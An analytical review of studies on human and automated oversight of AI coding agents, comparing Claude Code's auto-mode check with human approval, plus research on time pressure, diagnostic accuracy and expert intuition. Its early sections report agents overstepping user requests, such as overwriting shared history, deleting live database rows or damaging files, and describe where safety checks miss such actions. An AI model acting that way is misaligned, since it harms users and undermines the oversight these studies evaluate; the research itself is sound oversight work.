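Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on permission prompts. "Auto mode" replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check that blocks actions it judges dangerous. To compare the check with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

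Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check caught and how many only the tester caught. The remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
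| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, the number of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. As with the wildlife photographs, people did worse on the cases the machine got wrong.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in an agent's users, but fatigue may explain only part of the drop. The low-prevalence effect may also contribute, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has reason to expect another. A break would help a tired reviewer but would not change that expectation. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered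 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. With shorter sessions or more breaks, they would still have done far worse than the check.

### Whether the result justifies replacing people

Anthropic published these figures in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. A small bias could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. It matters more whether the testers' task resembled a developer's own work.

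The testers' situation differed from a real user's in at least two ways. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval could not destroy anything they cared about. They also had less of the knowledge that makes a user's judgement valuable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might try to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether the request included that, but a paid tester on an unfamiliar project may not.

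The March figure comes from only 52 actions, so sampling error alone could put the true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 11% in August therefore does not show that the check had improved. The 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so some are examples of people catching an agent's mistake during real work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not cover file edits.

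A reviewer can also catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall. The August article doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly refused commands. In March, however, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its high score.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers use. In March it wrote that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the check. Both statements are consistent with the tester study, which measured how carefully people reviewed actions rather than how carefully they could have. But the advice relies on people reviewing carefully when the stakes are high, and the study provides no evidence that they will.

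Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

### Approvals in real use

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests are probably safe. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5%. The tester study is better evidence because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

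Users' settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have turned them off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). Without an automated check, these users would often have no check.

Anthropic then compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

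This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them harmful, and 2,600 auto sessions, 62 of them harmful. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes had caused almost the same amount of harm. Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions to rule this out.

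### Everyday actions and standing rules

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond the request, for example by reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

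One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model allowed the actions it classified as fitting the request and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Participants | Average number of prompts | Share of excess actions blocked |
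|---|---|---|---|
| Participant approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed actions and asked about some | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second group comes closest to escalation. The model picked out ten actions for participants to judge, including all seven that went beyond the request, so it did not miss any through misplaced confidence. Participants then approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every excess action, but also three necessary ones, including the airport ride.

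Writing rules in advance might seem the safest approach, because people can decide calmly what they want before an agent puts a request in front of them. Yet this group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything, a difference that remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. (The difference of about 15 points from the second group did not.)

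The reason is that participants mostly chose to be asked. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants had 245 chances in total to block an excess action. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these actions and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who were no stricter when deciding later and approved 133. A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that the assistant carried out.

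Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" even for the private-information category, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful because every action went beyond the request. They could not know that in advance, and a general ban may have seemed too strict. Some also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the session that the assistant should never do something, then chose "ask" for the category and was asked to approve that same action. Participants approved it in 24 of these cases.

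It is less clear why people who had written rules approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The strictest participants never saw some of these prompts because their "never" rules had already blocked the action, but this explains only part of the gap. For example, 15 participants in the rules group approved a public post about their travels. If everyone whose rule blocked that prompt had seen it and refused, the approval rate would still have been 43%, compared with 21% and 30% in the other groups. Perhaps having written rules made people feel protected, although Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

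Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the pattern was similar without the added participants. A more serious limitation is that some of the "excess" actions were arguably helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and approving a $12 travel insurance policy is far less serious than approving the destruction of a database. The experiment measured whether people kept an assistant to its instructions, but many participants may not have wanted to do that.

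Still, the people in Yan's study who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the request, while Anthropic's professional testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third of the actions they saw went beyond the request. The testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Expertise alone evidently does not make people careful, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

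### What the approval screen shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, kept the requests the same and varied the information on the screen. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data. A user who is shown only the final step has no way to know this.

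They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, 20 to each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
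| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version added no facts, but placed a one-sentence summary above the buttons saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the relevant steps. Unsafe approvals fell by a further eight points, but with so few participants this could be chance. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about four. The summary did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with either the log or the summary.

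Better information also takes longer to read. At these speeds, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the organised summary. People probably would not keep reading for that long, and each participant in this experiment made only 12 decisions. Half the requests were also unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A screen that works under those conditions may help less when a developer sees only one dangerous request a month.

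Prompts in existing products can be worse than the short description. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's role in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fit both). In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file and was asked to approve a dense line of code that chained several commands. Short commands can be just as obscure. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever that file contains.

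Public reports over-represent dramatic failures and omit sessions in which a prompt prevented one, so these counts can't show how often prompts fail. They do show that some users had no realistic chance of making an informed decision. Paying more attention would not have helped those users unless they had also opened the file.

### How many decisions, and how large

Developers say they pay more attention to some permission requests than to others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they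 did so when a request was unexpected.

That is a sensible way to divide limited attention if people do what they say and can recognise a risky request. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so at least one of these conditions may often not hold. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who clicked "allow" 30 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

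Modestly reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In Yan's experiment, participants who received ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight seconds for those who received 18, but they blocked no more of the excess actions. The average time may have risen only because the easiest requests were removed, and a session of 18 actions was probably too short for participants to tire much. OpenAI reduced interruptions far more, from 720 to three, but Trębacz and colleagues did not measure how well users judged the remaining three.

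As a similar last resort, Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user for approval after its check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Involving a person at this point is reasonable, since the agent has repeatedly attempted things it should not do. But if the user sees the same kind of prompt as the testers did, the riskiest sessions will be left to the user, who is a weaker reviewer than the check. A message explaining what the check had blocked, and why, would give the user a basis for deciding.

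Hossain and colleagues suggest another way to select cases. The monitor behind their screen can return "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to label an action safe or unsafe. In a test on 240 cases, half of them violations, it returned "unknown" for only eight, six of which were violations. Sending just those eight to a person, with a note of the missing evidence, would be escalation in the strict sense. The monitor would still miss seven violations that it wrongly labelled safe, and nobody has tested how well people would handle the eight.

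The size of the decision also seems to matter. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns what they want done. They may often reject a plan because they want the task done differently rather than because they think it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, the rates show that people who approve nearly every command are willing to disagree with the agent when asked a question they can answer.

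When people review larger decisions, they can miss a mistaken step in a plan that otherwise looks good. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

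Zhong and colleagues propose dividing decisions by whether the user can undo the result. Their system lets an agent change files freely in a temporary layer, and the user reviews all the changes together before they become permanent. It interrupts the user during the work only for access that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, harmful changes remained for the final review, where the user could reject them if they noticed them among the agent's other changes.

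## Experiments on human judgement under time pressure

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the fuller approval screens approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long to review each request. A reviewer with a full queue may not have that time. The bank in the earlier example could keep giving each file ten minutes and let the queue grow, or have its officers read every file more quickly. The better choice depends partly on how much accuracy the officers lose by hurrying, and experiments on people working without a machine's advice give some idea of that loss.

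### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and researchers have also found it in monkeys, rodents and insects, according to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*. The leading explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a running total of evidence. Each moment adds random noise and some evidence, which on average favours the right answer. The person answers when the total reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. Someone in a hurry sets the limits closer together, so the total reaches one sooner, but noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong one.

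Let *v* be the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up. Let *σ* be the size of the noise and *z* the threshold, the distance from the starting point to either limit. The standard formulas, which *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* also uses, are

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*vz* / *σ*²))

average decision time = (*z* / *v*) × tanh(*vz* / *σ*²)

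Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

*Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* simulates choices with a drift of 0.7 and limits 2 units apart, so *z* is 1. About 80% of the simulated choices are right, which matches the formula if the noise is also 1. Changing only the threshold has the following effects.

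| Threshold | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 2.53 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.24 |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time taken by 72% and reduces accuracy by 13 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by 14 points but takes almost three times as long.

Hurrying can still produce the most right answers in a given time. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, proved that there is always a trade-off between speed and accuracy that maximises right answers per unit of time. Suppose the times in the table are minutes, and an officer needs another minute to open and close each file. At a threshold of 1, the officer decides 32 files an hour, 26 of them correctly. At 0.5, the officer decides 48 files, 32 of them correctly, which means six more right answers an hour but also ten more wrong ones.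 A manager who counted only completed files, or even only correct ones, would therefore reward the officer for hurrying.

The cost of a lower threshold also depends on the difficulty of the case, which the model represents by the drift.

| Case | Drift | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 4.9 points |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 80.2% | 66.8% | 13.4 points |
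| Easy | 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.5 points |

Time pressure reduces accuracy most on moderately difficult cases. On easy cases, a hurried person still gathers enough evidence, and on hard ones, the evidence is so weak that even a careful person does little better than chance. Escalated cases are often hard, so hurrying may lower an officer's accuracy by only a few percentage points. But that could be enough to erase the officer's advantage over the software, which may also have been only a few points.

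Measurements support the idea of a movable threshold. In a memory test described in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the average estimated threshold was 0.17 when the instructions stressed accuracy and 0.08 when they stressed speed. (These figures use a different scale from the tables.) The estimated drift also differed between the two conditions, so the instructions seem to have affected more than just the threshold. Researchers mostly fit the model to choices that take a second or two, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. The model can suggest how accuracy might change as a loan officer hurries, but it can't predict how many minutes the officer needs for a file.

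### Fewer cues and simpler rules

Time pressure can also change how a person reading a file decides. In experiments on choices between gambles, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people mainly worked faster under mild pressure, focused on the most important information as the pressure rose, and tended to switch to a simpler rule for choosing when it was severe.

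Recent experiments have directly measured the drop in the information people use under time pressure. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (2025), participants played two games about dividing money. When they had about one second to answer instead of two, the average number of times they looked up information fell from 2.17 to 1.39 in one game and from 2.21 to 1.66 in the other. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (2025), participants completed two searches in a row. As the pressure rose, accuracy fell slightly on the first search and steeply on the second. If the same happens with documents, a hurried officer will still read the first page of an application properly but check the bank statements at the back less carefully.

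The wording of a file may also matter more when a reviewer has little time. People often avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of possible gains and accept it when the same choice is described in terms of losses. An eye-tracking study, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), found that under time pressure this difference grew and people looked at less of the information. Reviewers who can see a machine's answer may also take the shortcut of copying it, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggests that people do this more under time pressure.

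Mild time pressure may not reduce how much information people use. In *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, doctors in training reported feeling short of time in 11 of 55 cases. They looked for an average of 8.1 pieces of information in those cases and 7.9 in the others. With so few time-pressured cases, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

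Using less information doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Suppose a bank considers whether an applicant's pay is steady, whether their debts are low and whether they have repaid past loans. Each fact counts for or against the applicant, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first fact outweighs the other two combined, so an officer who checks only whether pay is steady reaches the same answer as one who adds up all three.

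With weights of 3, 2 and 2, debts and past loans together outweigh pay, so the officer who checks only pay now reaches a different answer when both point the other way. If all combinations are equally common, this happens in a quarter of files. It happens less often if the facts tend to agree, as they would if most people with steady pay also had low debts.

Escalation changes this calculation because it selects files in which the evidence conflicts. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the total is furthest from zero when all three facts agree (7 points for or against) and closest when the pay points one way and the other two facts point the other way (1 point). Software that used these weights would be least confident about the second kind of file and would escalate it first. The shortcut and the full calculation give different answers only on these files, so if the full calculation is right on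 60% of them, the shortcut is right on 40%. An officer could therefore use the shortcut for years on ordinary applications without losing accuracy, then do worse than chance on the escalated ones.

People also apply complicated rules inconsistently. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models used no extra information, but they applied the same weights to the evidence every time. A hurried officer might therefore do better with a short checklist than by trying to weigh everything, although Goldberg's study didn't involve a deadline.

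### Experiments with doctors

Some of the most realistic experiments on time pressure have tested doctors. *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) reports three experiments in which residents (doctors in specialist training) in Saudi Arabia diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. In the best-known one, with 42 residents, the pressured group saw bars after each case showing the work and time left, with a message such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". The message was false, and there was no time limit. This group made 37% more errors than the other residents. In a second experiment, with 75 residents, time pressure also reduced accuracy. In the third, published earlier as *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), 37 residents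 saw the bars without the messages. They hardly sped up, and their accuracy didn't change.

Two larger studies found no loss of accuracy even though people worked faster. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 cases to 204 residents in Canada. They told the 2010 volunteers to be quick without making mistakes, and the 2011 volunteers to be careful and thorough. Because the groups came from different years, other differences between them could have hidden a small effect. Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions.

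In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) asked 39 emergency physicians for the three most likely diagnoses in each of two cases, and gave some of them only 62 seconds to read each case. Hardly anyone identified the disease in one case, so Monick and Zhang could analyse only the other, which described a blood clot in the lung. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on whether physicians listed the clot (p = 0.09). Among the 32 who listed it, those under time pressure were more likely to correctly rank it first, but the size of that effect is extremely uncertain, with odds anywhere from 1.4 to 121 times higher.

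Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, tested people who had to look things up, whereas the doctors in all of the experiments above had the facts of the case in front of them. The 109 participants (85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and eight nurses) answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then answered them again after searching the medical literature for up to three, six or nine minutes. After each question, they rated whether they had had enough time.

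| Experiment | People | Time per case, hurried v unhurried | Accuracy, hurried v unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALQahtani, bars only | 37 | 144 v 156 seconds | 52.5% v 53.5% |
| ALQahtani, bars and messages | 42 | 96 v 152 seconds | 33% v 51% |
| ALQahtani, second test of pressure with messages | 75 | 86 v 182 seconds | 44% v 53% |
| Norman and colleagues | 204 | 69 v 89 seconds | 44.5% v 45.0% |
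| Monteiro and colleagues | 198 | Shorter when hurried | No significant difference |
| Monick and Zhang | 39 | Shorter when hurried | No significant difference |
| van der Vegt and colleagues | 109 | Searches of up to 3, 6 or 9 minutes | 41.0% v 64.7% |

(ALQahtani gave half marks for partly correct diagnoses, so those figures are average scores. The last row compares questions on which people felt most and least pressed.)

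*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on doctors' reasoning, shows a similar pattern. It covers the 42-resident experiment, the two large studies that found no loss, and an experiment in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and then filled in a form. Those physicians did worse when they had less time for the form.

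### Why quick diagnoses are often right

Some evidence seems to suggest that speed improves accuracy. In Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents diagnosed written cases without a deadline. They averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on incorrect ones. The study compared each resident's times with their own, so the gap doesn't merely reflect better doctors being faster. Norman and colleagues likewise found that incorrect diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer.

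The likely reason is that doctors recognise easy cases quickly and spend longer on hard ones, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The drift-diffusion model can produce the same pattern. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that letting the drift vary between trials makes errors slower on average than correct answers. Comparing quick and slow answers therefore mostly compares easy and hard cases, so it can't show how having less time would affect someone's judgement of the same case.

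If a bank's officers make more mistakes on files that take 20 minutes than on files that take five, the reason may be that the longer files are more difficult. The bank could easily misread these records, conclude that long reviews are wasteful, and impose a five-minute limit. With less time, the officers might make even more mistakes on the difficult files.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how much the pressure sped people up. The two in which ALQahtani found a loss reduced the average time per case by 37% and 53%. Norman and colleagues' instructions reduced it by 22%, and ALQahtani's bars without messages reduced it by only 8%, which could have been chance. Small reductions in time may therefore do little harm. But the 53% reduction came with a smaller loss than the 37% reduction, so time alone doesn't explain the results.

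The false messages may also have had an effect by causing stress. In the 75-resident experiment, residents under time pressure rated their stress at 5.8, compared with 4.7 for the others, and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses (0.37 per case compared with 0.51). ALQahtani concludes that stress and the lack of alternatives reduced accuracy, but the statistical analysis found significant links only from time pressure to stress and from time pressure to fewer alternatives. It does not show that stress or fewer alternatives then led to more errors.

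ALQahtani also suggests that pressure harms accuracy only when cases are moderately difficult and doctors have limited experience. The claim about difficulty agrees with the drift-diffusion calculation, but the direct evidence for it is weak. When ALQahtani reanalysed only the four hardest cases from the 42-resident experiment, the effect of pressure was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Halving the number of cases makes any effect harder to detect, so this result doesn't show that pressure had no effect on the hardest cases. The full set of cases also wasn't clearly easier than Norman and colleagues' cases, since the unhurried residents averaged 51% on one set and 45% on the other.

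The evidence on experience is somewhat better. Pressure had no detectable effect on the more experienced half of the 42 residents (p = 0.65), although that group had only about 20 people. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, the emergency physicians were faster and more accurate than the residents. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics* (2025) found that time pressure made both expert and novice basketball players less accurate, but reduced the experts' accuracy less. Experience can't explain all the disagreement, because hurrying didn't significantly worsen the residents' performance in Monteiro and colleagues' study either.

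The most important difference between these written cases and escalation may be that people handling an escalation have to look things up. A doctor reading a written case has all the facts after about a minute, and more thinking can't supply missing medical knowledge. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that diagnostic errors usually come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, whether the doctor thinks quickly or slowly. Someone who can search for that knowledge has more to gain from extra time.

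van der Vegt and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Searching raised accuracy by 28.6 percentage points on questions where people felt little pressure, by 19.6 where they felt a medium amount and by 10.3 where they felt a lot. People under high pressure were also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one after searching. But the researchers grouped answers by how pressed people felt instead of by the limit they had assigned at random. Someone who can't find an answer is more likely to say there wasn't enough time, so some of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. People had also been less accurate on the high-pressure questions before they started searching (30.7% compared with 36.1%).

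For the bank, then, the kind of work an officer does matters as much as the number of minutes. An officer who only rereads the application is like the doctors with written cases, and may lose little if a surge cuts the time per file from ten minutes to eight. But if officers gather evidence by calling employers and a deadline leaves no time for calls, the bank may lose most of their advantage over the software on recent immigrants' files, even if they read just as carefully.

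A larger cut in time could also make escalation harmful. At 2,400 files a week, the bank's officers would have five minutes per file instead of ten, which is close to the largest reduction in the medical experiments. If their accuracy fell from 75% by the 9 points that ALQahtani found in the larger experiment, it would be 66%, still above the software's 60%, but the 18-point fall in the smaller experiment would bring it down to 57%. Diagnosing written cases and judging loans are very different tasks, so these figures show only that losses of this size are plausible.

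In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which residents had to stop partway through a case and do something else, such as solve a puzzle or answer a colleague's question. The interruptions had no clear effect on accuracy, even in the third experiment, which put all 30 participants under time pressure. They did significantly lengthen the work in the second experiment, and a reviewer with a fixed deadline might not be able to recover that time.

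### The dispute over expert intuition

In 1986 Klein and two colleagues published research on commanders of fire companies, who regularly make decisions with lives at stake and rarely have time to list their options and compare them. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the type of situation from more than a decade of experience, thought of a plausible plan and imagined carrying it out. They acted on the plan if it seemed to work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

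This way of deciding suits a deadline because recognition is fast. It can also draw on cues people find hard to describe. Kahneman and Klein cite nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular babies, the nurses identified signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

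Such studies mostly rely on interviews and observation, and often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. They can show how a fire commander chooses a plan, but not how often the plan is the best available or whether a slower decision would have been better.

Kahneman came from the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which studies the errors people make when they rely on mental shortcuts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when making them. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no clear difference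 in the other 65.

These two bodies of research mostly covered different tasks. When Kahneman and Klein compared them, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that develops only under two conditions. The signs a person can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have a chance to learn that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. For example, a burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it does. Someone who picks shares has neither reliable signs nor clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus among researchers that such expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

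Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because answers based on skill and answers based on a misleading shortcut come to mind in the same way. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at leading American universities got it wrong. A quick check would show that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20, but people are less likely to make such checks under a deadline.

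### Whether escalated cases meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of decisions that algorithms should make instead of people. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so a formula that uses those signs consistently does better than a loan officer. The argument is weaker for the applications a bank escalates, because defaults are more common among them than among loans in general and an officer may be able to obtain new evidence. However, the software has already used the most reliable signs in the application, and they did not settle the case.

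Software can give a file a low confidence score for different reasons. It may have been trained on few applicants who recently moved to the country, while an experienced officer has dealt with hundreds. The officer may then have a skill that the software lacks. Or the applicant's future may depend on something nobody can predict, such as whether a new employer will stay in business through the winter. No amount of experience would make an officer good at judging those files. The bank can't tell from the confidence score alone which kind of file it is escalating.

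Feedback is the harder condition to meet.

| Person deciding | Signs available | When the person learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commander | Often reliable, such as signs that a building is weakening | Usually within minutes or hours |
| Radiologist with an escalated scan | Useful in general, but weaker on doubtful scans | After further tests, if someone reports the result |
| Developer approving an agent's command | Reliable if the screen shows what the command will do | At once if something breaks, but perhaps never if data leaks |
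| Loan officer with an escalated file | Weak, unless the officer can obtain new evidence | After months or years if the loan goes ahead, and never after a refusal |

A loan officer can therefore spend ten years on escalated files and gain more confidence than skill. Kahneman and Klein describe a related problem, "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are often expert at some parts of their job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. A loan officer may be excellent at recognising forged payslips, which the employer can check the same day, but poor at predicting who will repay in three years' time. Success with payslips could make the officer equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

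Escalation also changes which cases reviewers practise on. Klein emphasises that real experts can notice when a situation is unusual, which requires knowing what a usual one looks like. If software decides nine-tenths of applications, a new officer sees few ordinary files and has less chance to learn what is usual. Telling the officer that the software was uncertain, which helped participants in the wildlife experiment, might partly compensate by prompting the officer to slow down.

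Reviewers can't be relied on to recognize which cases need more time. In Staal and colleagues' study, residents were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were right. But residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate. Residents wanted to consult other sources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. If officers are similar and each decides when to call an employer, many of their calls would be about files that didn't need one.

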